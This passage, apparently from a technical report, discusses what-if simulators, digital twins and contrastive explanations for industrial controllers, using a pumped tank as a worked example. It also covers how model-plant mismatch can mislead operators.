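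In the last row, the operator holds for an hour and then lets the controller catch up. This costs no more than the original plan if the pumps are equally efficient at every flow, because the plant pumps the same volume at each price. It also keeps the tank at 3.0 m for the hour in which the upstream unit might start. But the tank fills twice as fast in the second hour, so the operator should look at the whole curve, not only the final level.

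A run should therefore last until the delayed effects of both choices have occurred, or until the tool can assign a value to those that remain. The longest run the software allows isn't always suitable, because the disturbance forecast becomes less reliable over time, as does the model in a more complicated plant.

### A learned simulator for wastewater

In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) measured how this error grows in CCSS-RS, a simulator they trained on plant records. It is meant to help an operator compare two aeration plans for the next 12 to 36 hours. Bacteria in the treatment tanks turn ammonium into nitrate when there is enough oxygen, and turn nitrate into nitrogen gas when there is little. The plant switches between these high- and low-oxygen phases every two or three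 hours.

The data come from one tank at the Avedøre works near Copenhagen, which treats wastewater equivalent to that of 350,000 people. They cover June 2022 to June 2024 in 906,815 time steps, spaced 1 to 20 minutes apart. 43% of the values are missing. The researchers trained on the first 70% of the record and tested on the rest.

CCSS-RS first reads 512 past steps and compresses them into an estimate of the current state. It accounts for how long ago each sensor last reported, so missing readings don't have to be filled in. It then rolls the state forward using only the future control plan and the outside influences. Three subnetworks handle different operating regimes, and a weighting between them discourages implausibly rapid switching. Training penalises the network if one long run differs from two shorter runs joined end to end. The output is a range of likely values, with a separate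 probability that nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, is exactly zero, as it is in 35% of the readings. A run of 1,000 steps takes 1.2 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Over 10,000 test runs of that length, the root-mean-square error (RMSE, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.696 across all five variables. This was 40 to 46% lower than for two versions of an established method, whose predictions were nearly flat in the two test periods the paper plots. On 64 runs, the researchers also made a stricter comparison, against the assumption that nothing changes, and the predictions for two of the five variables failed.

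| Variable | Normal range (mg/L) | RMSE over 1,000 steps | Better than assuming no change throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | 0.1–12 | 0.822 | Yes |
| Nitrate | 0.5–10 | 0.998 | Yes |
| Dissolved oxygen | 0.5–2.0 | 0.273 | Yes |
| Nitrous oxide | 0–2 | 0.143 | No |
| Suspended solids | Not stated | 0.538 | No |

The nitrous oxide predictions fail even though their error is the smallest in the table, which shows why an error figure needs a point of comparison. For the other three variables, the predictions remained useful for about 33 hours at the typical sampling rate.

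In 5,000 test runs, the error rose slowly with run length, from 0.496 at 100 steps to 0.661 at 1,000. When the researchers removed the penalty for inconsistency between long and short runs, the error rose by 11.7% at 1,000 steps but barely changed at 100. A simulator that does well over an hour or two may therefore have faults that only a longer test will reveal.

The researchers tested sensor outages by hiding some of the readings from just before the run. Losing the last 60 steps of ammonium data raised the ammonium error by 2.2%. Losing 360 steps of four sensors at once raised it by 6.3%, and the nitrate error by 9.6%. These increases are small, but they are averages over a very long run. A poor starting estimate probably causes most of its error in the first few hours, so an operator asking about that period may see larger increases than the averages suggest.

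These figures measure predictions under the control plan that the plant actually followed. The what-if runs changed the plan, so they had no real outcome to compare with. In two selected periods, Simethy and colleagues raised or lowered the dissolved oxygen target by 0.2 mg/L. At the two points they report, raising it increased predicted ammonium by between 0.5 and 1.4 mg/L, and lowering it reduced predicted ammonium by between 1.1 and 2.3 mg/L. This is the reverse of what one would expect if more oxygen helps bacteria remove ammonium. They note that the response can depend on the operating phase, and they describe the results as learned associations, not proven effects.

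Another, simpler possible explanation is that the network learned cause and effect backwards. The plant regulates its treatment partly by the ammonium level. If it tends to supply more oxygen when ammonium is high, the records will show high oxygen targets and high ammonium together, and a network could learn that the first leads to the second. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but an operator who followed the predictions could turn the air down when ammonium is high and the plant needs more of it.

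The what-if runs also kept the recorded inflow, temperature, blower airflow and treatment phases. Keeping the inflow is reasonable, although an operator would have only a forecast of it. Keeping the airflow is less reasonable, because the blowers would normally have to supply more air to reach a higher oxygen target. The phases also depend on ammonium and nitrate, so a different plan could change when the plant switches between them. These are open-loop runs, as the paper's title says, and they leave out responses that the real plant would have.

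In another demonstration, the researchers ranked eight plans. A smoothed version of the recorded oxygen targets came first and the recorded plan fifth. Predicted nitrous oxide counted for a quarter of the score, even though the simulator had predicted it no better than an assumption of no change. The winning plan also differed most from what the plant had done, so the records may provide the least evidence about it. The researchers present the ranking as a way to choose plans for closer study, with an operator or engineer reviewing them before anyone changes the plant. They describe CCSS-RS as a simulator that could become part of a digital twin, "not … a deployed digital twin".

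### A twin of a working reactor

A digital twin, in the stricter sense, stays synchronised with the equipment it represents. The twin of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, synchronises once a second. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator starts a prediction before moving a control rod. The prediction is meant to reach 10 seconds ahead.

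The reactor shows why a simulation may need more than the latest reading. Most of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction appear almost immediately, but about 0.75% come later, from the decay of fission products. The model divides these products into six groups, with average delays from about a third of a second to 75 seconds. Nobody measures the amount in each group, but it affects how the power will change. Two reactors at the same power can therefore respond differently if one's power has been steady and the other's has just been rising. The twin uses a Kalman filter to estimate these amounts and the neutron population. If the data link fails, it continues from the model's predictions until measurements return.

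The longest delays also suggest that 10 seconds is too short to show the full effect of a rod movement. The temperature forecast extends further ahead but takes about 100 seconds to compute, so its first 100 seconds have already passed by the time it appears. If the operator makes another move before the calculation finishes, it starts again.

Simulating faster means losing some accuracy. A detailed simulation of the neutrons took about two hours, so the team trained a fast neural network on about 2,500 such simulations. The network's predictions differed from the simulations by 3.62% on average. The researchers also had measurements from more than 60 gold foils, which become more radioactive as more neutrons reach them. The detailed simulation differed from these measurements by 6.75% on average, and the network by 17.81%. Comparing the network only with the detailed simulation would have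 greatly understated its error.

The team compared the complete twin with the reactor over two cycles in which the reactor went from zero power to 10%, then to 65% and back to zero. Predicted power differed from measured power by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the curves that relate rod position to reactivity (how strongly the chain reaction grows or dies away) and to errors passed from one model to the next. As with CCSS-RS, the figure comes from comparing predictions with what the reactor did. The researchers did not simulate alternative rod movements on the twin and then carry them out on the reactor to check the predicted differences.

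The reactor's data reach the twin through a data diode, a device that passes information in only one direction, so the twin can't send commands to the reactor's control system. It can send them to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which moves a rod containing indium foil. Trying a suggested action on the rig is still an experiment on the plant, because the rod slightly changes the reactor's neutron population. When the researchers calibrated the rig, an operator had to make compensating moves to keep the reactor steady.

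### Tracking simulators in use

Companies installed tracking simulators in plants well before either of these projects, but it is easier to find out where they were installed than how operators used them. In *Application Of Tracking Simulator To Steam Reforming Process*, Fukano, Onoe and colleagues describe how the control-system supplier Yokogawa ran one beside a real unit that makes hydrogen for fuel cells. The simulator adjusted its own parameters, estimated the gas composition and predicted the unit's behavior. *Online Simulation at Machine Level* (2024), a systematic review, reports that a commercial version followed, but says that the simulator served mainly as a virtual sensor. In other words, people used it more to learn the unit's present state than to try different moves.

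Yokogawa's *Utilization of Tracking Simulator and its Application to the Future Plant Operation* shows a screen of regularly updated predictions, and *MIRROR PLANT On-line Plant Simulator and its Applications* describes a product that fits a physical model to live data to assist operators. Both are suppliers' descriptions of their own technology, so they are weak evidence of how operators use it. At Petronor, the refinery's own engineers installed the automatic controller for the six most important plants of the hydrogen network, and staff can see the optimiser's results. This is good evidence that the surrounding system works in a refinery, but the evidence for the what-if simulation comes from the two case studies.

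For offshore production, Equinor's *Advisory Systems and Prediction Results* describes software that can forecast minutes or hours ahead and warn of a limit. It can attach a 95% range to each value and list the forecast's assumptions, such as constant inlet conditions and no equipment failures. Both features would be valuable on any what-if screen. The document calls its look-ahead example "conceptual" and says it still requires integration, so it isn't evidence that anyone uses the software on a platform. The wastewater evidence is at a similar stage, because CCSS-RS has run only on past data.

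The best-documented case is SCORPIO, a system that monitors the core of a nuclear reactor. Berg, Hval and Jørgensen (1987), in *The core surveillance system SCORPIO and its validation against measured pressurised-water reactor data*, described a fast simulator that could predict the core's behaviour and a companion program that proposed how to run the reactor in the near future. *Evaluation of SCORPIO by comparison to Catawba and Ringhals data*, written with staff from two power companies, reports tests on a live Swedish plant and a separate evaluation of the predictive part using measurements from an American plant. According to *The SCORPIO core surveillance system*, one mode follows the present core while the other makes predictions, and the two run in parallel. An operator can therefore look ahead while still monitoring the reactor's current condition.

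A version of SCORPIO for Russian-designed reactors has been in use at the Dukovany plant in the Czech Republic since 1999. Molnar and Vocka, of the Czech nuclear research institute at Řež, report that it runs on four units there and two at Bohunice in Slovakia, and call it a valuable tool for operators and reactor physicists. *ProcSee Deliveries* (2024), a list from IFE, the Norwegian institute that developed SCORPIO, adds two units at Kola in Russia. The Czech and Slovak regulators licensed the system for checking that the core stays within its operating limits. These installations are much stronger evidence of control-room use than a demonstration, even though the reports come from the developers. But the licence concerns surveillance, and neither report gives figures for how often operators use the predictive mode or how often a prediction changes what they do.

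## How to answer "why this move rather than that?"

Two simulated curves show that the tank reaches 3.8 m under the controller's plan and stays at 3.0 m if the operator keeps pumping, but not why the controller chose the fuller tank. A contrastive explanation gives the reason by stating only what differs between the two moves. For the tank, the answer might be that cutting the pumping moves electricity use into the cheap hours, and the saving outweighs the penalty for the high level. The tank's area and the steady inflow also shaped the plan, but they are the same for both moves, so the explanation leaves them out.

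In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed social science research and concluded that people ask for contrastive explanations (why this rather than that) because a complete list of causes is too much to take in. Most of the software Miller surveyed accepted contrastive questions but did not work out how the two cases differed. Plotting two curves on one graph also leaves that difference for the operator to work out.

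### The comparison inside the question

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) starts from Denis Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses the bank robber Willie Sutton to illustrate the difficulty. Sutton said he robbed banks because that was where the money was, which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places but not why he robbed anything at all.

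Krarup and colleagues also showed 15 people computer-generated plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. That question is ambiguous for a pump, because the alternative to "cut pumping" could be to hold 1,000 m³/h, to cut by less, or to make the same cut an hour later.

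A wrong guess about which alternative the operator has in mind can produce a correct but misleading answer. Suppose engineers let the tank's controller plan for levels up to 3.8 m, leaving a 0.2 m margin below the high limit. The operator asks why it cut pumping to 800 m³/h, and the alternative they have in mind is holding 1,000. The tool instead tests a deeper cut, to 700, and reports that this would take the level above 3.8 m. The operator may conclude that the ceiling caused the cut and raise it to 3.9 m to get more pumping. The controller would then cut pumping further, to 775 m³/h, because storing more water saves more money.

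If the software asks the operator for the foil, it doesn't have to guess it. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), an explicit foil lets the software give less information overall while explaining more about why its plan is better than the one the user expected. After each answer, the operator may propose another foil, such as a shorter hold. But Miller warns that getting people to state a foil may be difficult or even infeasible, and an operator dealing with several alarms may not have time to.

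The tool can instead use the controller's second choice as the foil. That works when the options are distinct, such as which of four pumps to start. With a flow rate, which varies continuously, the second choice after 800 m³/h may be 801, and explaining that difference is useless. The tool could also predict what the operator would have done. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes software that recommends physical exercises. Its foil is the wrong answer a non-expert would most likely give, which it predicts from people's earlier choices. The paper suggests using the recommended treatment as the foil where medical guidelines exist. A plant's written operating procedure could serve the same purpose.

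Some methods search for the nearest alternative that would have done better. This suits a review of a past shift, but it may return a move that the operator never considered. Whichever alternative the tool uses, its answer should begin by stating it, for example "compared with holding 1,000 m³/h for two hours".

### Fixing the operator's move and solving again

An MPC controller already contains an optimiser that can compare the two moves. The tool adds the operator's move as a constraint, leaves everything else unchanged and solves again. It then reports how much worse the best plan with that move scores on the controller's objective, or which limit makes the move impossible. Krarup and colleagues apply this forced-foil method to planning software. They turn the user's question into a constraint, run the same planner again and show the two plans together. The user can then add further constraints.

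Suppose pumping a cubic metre takes half a kilowatt-hour, and a kilowatt-hour costs €0.20 more in the two expensive hours than afterwards. (The difference in the earlier cost table was smaller, equivalent to €0.08.) The optimiser also adds a €20 penalty for each metre the peak level rises above 3.5 m.

The cut postpones pumping 400 m³, which shifts 200 kWh to the cheap hours and saves €40. The level peaks 0.3 m above 3.5 m, which costs €6 in penalties. When the tool fixes pumping at 1,000 m³/h for two hours and solves again, both the saving and the penalty disappear. The controller's plan is therefore €34 better overall, and the tool can report all three figures.

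The €6 penalty represents an engineer's judgement about how undesirable a high level is, not money the plant will actually pay. An operator can dispute that judgement while accepting the forecast. Holding would be cheaper than the cut only if the penalty exceeded about €133 per metre.

If the tool fixes the move for only the first 15 minutes, the optimiser then catches up by pumping at about 771 m³/h, much as the controller did after the half-hour hold, and the extra cost is zero.

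If the optimiser has found the true minimum, the extra cost can never be negative, because the original plan was already the cheapest in that model and adding a requirement can't produce a cheaper one. An operator could submit a hundred alternatives without finding a cheaper plan, even if the model were badly wrong. The €34 therefore explains well why the controller chose the cut, but it doesn't independently confirm that the cut is better.

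### When the choice would change

If the price difference fell below €0.03 per kWh, shifting 200 kWh would save less than the €6 penalty, so holding would be cheaper than the cut. An operator may find this flip point more useful than the €34 because it is easy to compare with tomorrow's electricity prices.

However, the controller can also choose moves between these two. Pumping at 875 m³/h fills the tank only to 3.5 m, shifts 125 kWh and incurs no penalty.

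| Price difference per kWh | Advantage of 800 m³/h over holding | Advantage of 875 m³/h over holding |
|---|---|---|
| €0.20 | €34.00 | €25.00 |
| €0.08 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| €0.05 | €4.00 | €6.25 |
| €0.03 | €0.00 | €3.75 |

The controller would therefore abandon the cut to 800 m³/h once the difference fell below €0.08, even though that cut would still be cheaper than holding. A tool that reports only €0.03 is correct about the operator's foil but misleading about when the controller will change its plan.

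Optimisation researchers study the general question of how a problem's parameters would have to change for a different solution to become the best one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) defines three types of answer and finds that one of them, the relative type, takes roughly as long to compute as solving the original problem. Pumps that can only be on or off make the calculation harder, because the optimiser has to represent their states as whole numbers. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) offers a fast approximate method for such problems when several constraints can change.

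The question matters in refineries because many of their controllers get economic targets from a linear program, whose answers can change abruptly. As Siang and O'Connor (2025) explain in *Explainable LP-MPC*, the best solution lies at a corner of the region the limits allow. It can stay there while prices change and then jump to another corner, so one disturbance or a small change in a limit may alter the whole control strategy. If operators can't find out why the program is cutting the feed rate, they may switch off the entire controller.

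Commercial systems report a shadow price for each limit the plant has reached, which is the change in total cost if that limit moved by one unit. For the tank, raising the 3.8 m ceiling by 10 cm would shift another 25 kWh, saving €5 and adding €2 in penalties, so the extra 10 cm is worth €3. In a larger controller, a shadow price shows that a limit matters but not which valve or pump is keeping the plant there.

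Siang and O'Connor divide each shadow price among the inputs that are still free to move. In one example, a limit has a shadow price of about 56 per unit, made up of a gain of 81 from input 1 and a loss of 25 from input 2. Input 1 is also the best input for another limit, but input 2 is 92% as effective there, so the method assigns input 1 to the first limit. An engineer can compare these pairings with the controller's original design to look for a wrongly set limit.

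### When a limit rules the move out

Suppose the operator asks about pumping at 600 m³/h for both expensive hours. That would break the 3.8 m ceiling and the 4.0 m high limit, so the optimiser finds no acceptable plan. If the tool mentions only the ceiling, the operator may persuade an engineer to raise it and then find that the high limit blocks the move too.

In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2026) explains such failures with irreducible infeasible sets. Each is a group of conditions that can't all hold at once, but removing any one makes the rest compatible. At the tank, one set contains the two hours at 600 m³/h, the inflow and the 3.8 m ceiling, and another has the high limit instead of the ceiling. The tool should report both sets. Sarwar's test cases include a water-level monitoring system.

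Sarwar also points out that a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. In hybrid systems, which combine on-off switches with continuous quantities such as levels, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. A separate analysis can sometimes prove that no plan exists within stated bounds.

Merhout and Inclezan's program for scheduling nurses shows how an explanation can overstate a solver's result. A user asks why a nurse called Howard isn't on the day shift on a particular date. The program adds that shift as a requirement, solves again and reports which staff preferences the new schedule violates. The solver couldn't finish, so the program stopped it and used the latest schedule it had found. The program still reports that all possible schedules would violate a policy, although the search had not established this, and adds a note that other schedules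 may violate different policies. A plant tool that stops its solver early should describe the result as "the best plan found in the time available".

A limit can also explain a move that the operator would rather omit. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22°C with an upper limit of 25°C, where the controller starts cooling because it predicts that sunshine would otherwise raise the temperature to 28°C. The method uses the optimiser's multipliers, or shadow prices, to find the limit with the greatest influence, then removes the action and checks whether the prediction breaks that limit. For the tank, this check would reject the 3.8 m ceiling as the reason for the cut, because the level would stay at 3.0 m without it. A preference that the designers expressed as a penalty rather than a firm limit has no multiplier of its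 own, so the method relies on removing the action.

### Learned controllers

A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has no optimisation problem to solve again. Many training methods do, however, estimate Q(s,a), the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. The difference

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

estimates how much better a is than b. If the reward is the negative of the tank's costs, and the actions are a two-hour cut and a two-hour hold, the difference is 34.

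An action usually lasts for one control step, so Q(s,b) assumes that the policy regains control after 15 minutes, cuts to 771 m³/h and makes up the lost storage. The difference is close to zero, as it was when the optimiser's requirement covered only the first 15 minutes. It measures how much acting now matters, which may be very little if the controller can postpone the move.

A single number also hides the trade-off behind it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) distinguishes methods that contrast outcomes from methods that contrast objectives. To contrast objectives, designers can split the reward into parts and train a value for each, so that the tank's 34 appears as 40 for electricity minus 6 for the high level.

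A method that contrasts outcomes comes from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their example is a grid in which an agent has to reach a corner while avoiding traps and a monster. The user asks why the agent moves up and then right instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. The method first builds a foil policy from the question:

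Q_foil(s,a) = Q_learned(s,a) + Q_question(s,a)

The added term makes the requested moves score higher than the agent's own. It fades as the simulation moves away from the starting situation, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The software then simulates both policies with the same model, translates the results into descriptions such as "next to a trap", and reports the descriptions that apply only to the agent's policy. For the tank, these would include "level above 3.5 m" and "electricity use moved to cheap hours". The report would leave out the final level, because both runs end at 3.0 m after six hours.

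The foil is a policy, so simulating it means running a closed-loop rollout. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) instead compares a user's fixed route with the best policy in search-and-rescue problems, and acknowledges that real users would change course. But van der Waa and colleagues' foil can depart from the user's request if another move has a higher expected reward, so a tool should show the moves it simulated. The descriptions also omit exact amounts, so "above 3.5 m" covers both 3.51 m and 3.99 m.

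Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to recover the future states that led the agent to its Q-values. They proved that this is impossible in general from the Q-values alone. If two routes both earn 2 points, a value of 2 doesn't reveal which one the estimate rests on. Their solution is to record more during training. Each time the training program updates Q, it also updates a "belief map", H(s,a), which counts the states expected to follow, with later ones discounted if the designers choose:

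H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a′) − H(s,a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount, 1(s,a) adds one visit to the present state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the best action there. Q follows the same rule with the reward in place of the visit. If H and Q both start at zero, Q always equals the sum of the expected visits multiplied by their rewards. The difference in expected visits between two actions is H(s,a) − H(s,b). If each two-hour move is treated as a single action and there is no discount, the tank's map would show nine quarter-hours above 3.5 m for the cut and none for the hold.

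Yau and colleagues tried this on blackjack, a pole balanced on a cart, and a simulated taxi. In one taxi situation, comparing the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good. In another, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in place. With neural networks, the match with Q is only approximate, though still useful. The method also works best with few variables. A greater obstacle for a plant is that engineers must collect the maps during training, so they can't add them to a policy that is already running.

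Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for the smallest change to a sequence of actions that would have earned a higher reward. They measure the change by

D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

where a is an original action, a′ is its replacement and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising the tank's pumping from 800 to 1,000 m³/h for eight quarter-hours gives a distance of 8 × 200/800, or about 2. Because the formula divides by the original action, starting a stopped pump counts as an enormous change unless δ is large.

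The software trains a new policy to maximise the reward minus a weight times D. Designers can also require the policy to follow a fixed rule in certain situations. In an example covering an hour of insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, the search raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7 while following a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose was below 100 mg/dL.

In a simulated moon landing, the search found a better alternative for 81% of test runs, compared with 61% for running the original policy again. This fell to 31% when both engine controls had to be zero at low sideways speeds, and a plant's operating rules could restrict the search just as severely. The test sets were small: 12 runs for the lander and 18 for diabetes. If an MPC controller's plan is already the best in its model, a search in the same model will find nothing better. The method is more useful for a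 policy that may have learned imperfectly, or for reviewing a past move once the real inflow is known.

### Tests outside games and grid worlds

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic apply some of these ideas to a simulated bike-sharing network based on New York's. A trained policy reads 38 quantities and decides how many bikes to move between five stations. The researchers use the kind of counterfactual search described earlier to look for a similar situation where the policy would have acted differently.

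One test compared four methods on 100 situations. The three that search through the simulator took an average of 35, 71 and 191 seconds per explanation. Those times may be acceptable for the tank, whose controller acts every 15 minutes, but they are slow compared with a refinery controller that recalculates every minute. A generative network produced each explanation in under a millisecond after many hours of training, but only 82% of the situations it generated were plausible. The rest broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes fit at a station. Its explanations also changed about 69% of the quantities on average, so they hardly isolate what made the difference.

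The researchers had to modify the simulator so it could restart from any intermediate state. They measured speed and plausibility but have not yet tested whether the explanations help anyone.

Naagarajan and colleagues worked with problems closer to plant control: a simulated greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and a chemical process. They scored each explanation by how well it agreed with a reference answer written by people. In the greenhouse, their method scored 0.478, against 0.311 for LIME, a general-purpose method that attributes a decision to its current inputs. They report a score of about 0.88 after two or three days spent adjusting their method to a particular application.

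They also call all three of their sources of evidence essential, but the chemical-process results don't support this. The full method scored 0.406 there, and 0.415 without the part that looks for patterns in historical data. Such patterns may describe when a controller tends to act, but they aren't part of the optimiser's calculation unless its designers put them there. The method also needs access to the optimisation problem, so the researchers leave learned policies that don't have one to future work.

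### The controller's reason and the plant's future

The explanation "The controller cut pumping because the tank will peak at 3.8 m" combines two claims. The first is that the controller chose the cut because its model predicted a peak of 3.8 m, and the second is that the real tank will peak at that level. An operator needs to know which claim the tool's evidence supports.

A model's prediction can explain the controller's move even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the inflow meter reads 1,000 m³/h when the real flow is 1,050. If the controller doesn't correct for the difference, the level will reach 4.0 m after two hours instead of the predicted 3.8 m, but the prediction still explains the cut. Yau and colleagues found a similar case in blackjack, with an agent trained on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. Its belief map exaggerated the chance of going over 21 after taking another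 card, which explained why it stopped too early.

A separate simulator can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose it includes the pipes downstream of the tank and correctly predicts that the cut will prevent a high-pressure alarm. A tool that compares the two runs might report that the controller cut pumping to avoid the alarm. But the controller has no pressure reading and acted only on electricity prices and the level penalty. An operator who believes the tool may expect another cut the next time pressure rises, but the controller won't make one when power is cheap.

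The same risk arises when van der Waa and colleagues' method uses a simulation model trained separately from the agent. The simulation may predict the consequences well without representing what the agent learned. In the cart experiment, Yau and colleagues found that repeated simulations followed the same path every time, while the belief map spread over many possible states. They attribute the difference to the agent's coarse readings, which left it much less certain about what would follow.

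To explain the controller, the tool therefore has to use the controller's model, costs and stored corrections, or values recorded during its training. To predict the plant, it should use the most accurate model available, preferably one that doesn't share the controller's errors. At the tank, the answer could read: "The controller's model predicts a peak of 3.8 m and a €34 advantage over holding. The separate simulator predicts a peak of 3.95 m." An operator who sees both predictions knows why the controller made the cut and has a reason to check the inflow meter.

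## How a wrong model can approve a wrong move

Many what-if tools run only the controller's own model. When such a tool predicts, as the optimiser did, that reducing pumping will work better than holding it steady, the match shows that the optimiser calculated correctly, but it is no evidence that the model fits the plant.

### What the agreement leaves out

Call the controller's move A and the operator's alternative B. The model predicts a cost for each, and the real cost differs from the prediction by some error. So

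real cost of A − real cost of B = (predicted A − predicted B) + (error in A − error in B)

The controller has already calculated the first bracket, and the tool recalculates it. The second bracket comes from model-plant mismatch. When the simulation uses the controller's model as the plant, the second bracket is always zero, however large it is in reality. The tool reported that the cut beat the hold by €34, but that ranking was right only if the model overstated the cut's advantage by less than €34.

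The equation also shows that a large error cancels if it is the same for both moves, while a small error that affects only one of them may reverse the ranking. Errors don't cancel when moves are checked against limits, because each move is checked separately.

### A faulty meter and a weak pump

Suppose the tank's inflow rises to 1,100 m³/h just as the expensive period begins, but the meter sticks at 1,000 m³/h. Under the controller's plan, the tank now gains 300 m³ an hour instead of 200 m³, so its level reaches 4.2 m after two hours instead of 3.8 m. If the operator holds pumping at 1,000 m³/h, the level rises to 3.4 m instead of staying at 3.0 m.

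Both predictions are 0.4 m too low, so the 0.8 m difference between them is still right. The tool also correctly predicts how much more water the cut stores and how much electricity use it moves to the cheap hours. But it predicts that the cut will leave the level 0.2 m below the high limit, when the real level would pass that limit by 0.2 m.

Suppose instead that the meter is accurate but the pump has begun to deliver only 90% of what the controller commands. A command of 800 m³/h produces 720 m³/h, and a command of 1,000 produces 900. After two hours the levels are 4.12 m and 3.4 m. The difference between them has shrunk to 0.72 m because the difference in pumping is also only 90% of what was commanded.

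| | Model | Meter reads 100 m³/h low | Pump delivers 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after two hours at 800 m³/h | 3.8 m | 4.2 m | 4.12 m |
| Level after two hours at 1,000 m³/h | 3.0 m | 3.4 m | 3.4 m |
| Difference | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.72 m |
| Time to reach 4.0 m if pumping stays at 800 m³/h | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 47 min |

If an operator holds the pumping rate constant, the level rises by 0.2 m an hour in both cases when it should be steady. The level gauge alone can't show which fault is responsible.

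Simethy and colleagues argue that their wastewater simulator exists to compare plans, so ranking the plans consistently matters more than getting each curve exactly right. The faulty meter partly supports this argument. A comparison still holds when an error affects both plans equally, but an operator also has to know whether a plan is allowed. Ammonium is the main quantity the Avedøre works has to control in its discharged water, so staff there need the predicted amount as well as the ranking.

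The last row of the table matters most for a takeover. Suppose the controller stops responding and leaves the pumps at 800 m³/h. With the 15-minute delay used earlier, the operator has 2 hours 15 minutes to begin the takeover by the model's estimate, but only 1 hour 25 minutes in reality because the meter is faulty.

The same error also undermines the plan for what to do after taking over. Suppose the operator waits until the gauge reads 3.8 m and then returns the pumps to 1,000 m³/h. The model predicts that the level will rise to 3.9 m during the delay and stay there, below the limit, so the operator appears to have taken over in time. In the real tank, the level reaches 3.95 m during the delay, keeps rising because 1,000 m³/h no longer matches the inflow, and passes the limit 15 minutes later.

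### A response that reverses

Neither fault changes which move leaves the tank fuller. A model can get even that wrong if the plant's response changes direction.

Suppose a reactor's yield, in per cent, depends on its temperature T in °C as follows:

yield = 90 − 0.05 × (T − 92)²

The yield peaks at 92 °C and falls on both sides. Engineers built the controller's model when the reactor ran at 87 °C, where each extra degree added half a percentage point of yield. The model is a straight line, so it predicts the same gain per degree at every temperature.

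The reactor now runs at 94 °C, and the controller proposes 98 °C. The model predicts that the yield would rise by 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 points, but it would really fall by 1.6 points, from 89.8% to 88.2%. The operator asks what would happen at 92 °C, where the real yield is highest. The tool predicts a loss of 1.0 point, though the yield would really rise by 0.2 points. The tool would also predict a loss at any other temperature below 94 °C, so the more of them the operator tried, the more consistent the evidence for 98 °C would appear.

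The straight-line model has exactly the right slope at 87 °C, and a test between 86 and 88 °C would have revealed no problem. The error comes from using the model 7 to 11 degrees away from where the engineers fitted it.

The oxygen predictions from Avedøre may be a real example of a model getting the direction of an effect wrong. The ranking of eight plans follows the same odd pattern as the other what-if runs. Raising the oxygen target by 0.1 mg/L throughout came last, with about 60% more predicted ammonium than the recorded plan, and lowering it by the same amount came second, with about 40% less. Simethy and colleagues suggest that the response depends on the treatment phase, and they could be right. The simulator can't show whether they are, because running it again would only repeat the disputed prediction.

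### When new readings correct the plan

The level of 4.2 m assumes that the pumps follow the original plan for the full two hours. An MPC controller replans every 15 minutes from the actual level, which removes much of the error.

Suppose the tank's controller is always set to reach 3.8 m at the end of the expensive period. With the faulty meter, the gauge shows 3.15 m after the first 15 minutes instead of 3.10 m. That leaves less room to fill, so the controller raises pumping from 800 to about 814 m³/h. It makes a similar correction at every step, reaching about 1,060 m³/h in the last 15 minutes. The level ends at 3.85 m, slightly too high but safe. The controller does not detect the fault and continues to assume an inflow of 1,000 m³/h throughout.

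A controller that stores its prediction errors can calculate from the extra 0.05 m that 100 m³/h more is entering the tank than the meter shows. It then pumps at about 914 m³/h for the rest of the period, and the tank ends at 3.8 m, as planned.

A controller can run a plant quite well with a model that makes poor two-hour predictions, because eight new readings will correct it along the way. The what-if tool has to predict the whole two hours now, without those readings. Even a closed-loop rollout won't show the corrections if the tool simulates the plant with the controller's own model, because the simulated level then matches the controller's predictions exactly.

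A stored correction can also be based on the wrong cause. With the weak pump, the tank gains an extra 80 m³/h during the cut, which the controller records as inflow. This corrects the prediction for the cut. But if the operator then tests a takeover at 1,500 m³/h, the corrected model predicts that the level will fall by 0.84 m an hour. The real pump would deliver only 1,350 m³/h and lower the level by 0.7 m an hour. Emergency takeovers usually involve a large change in pumping, so a weak pump causes the largest prediction errors there.

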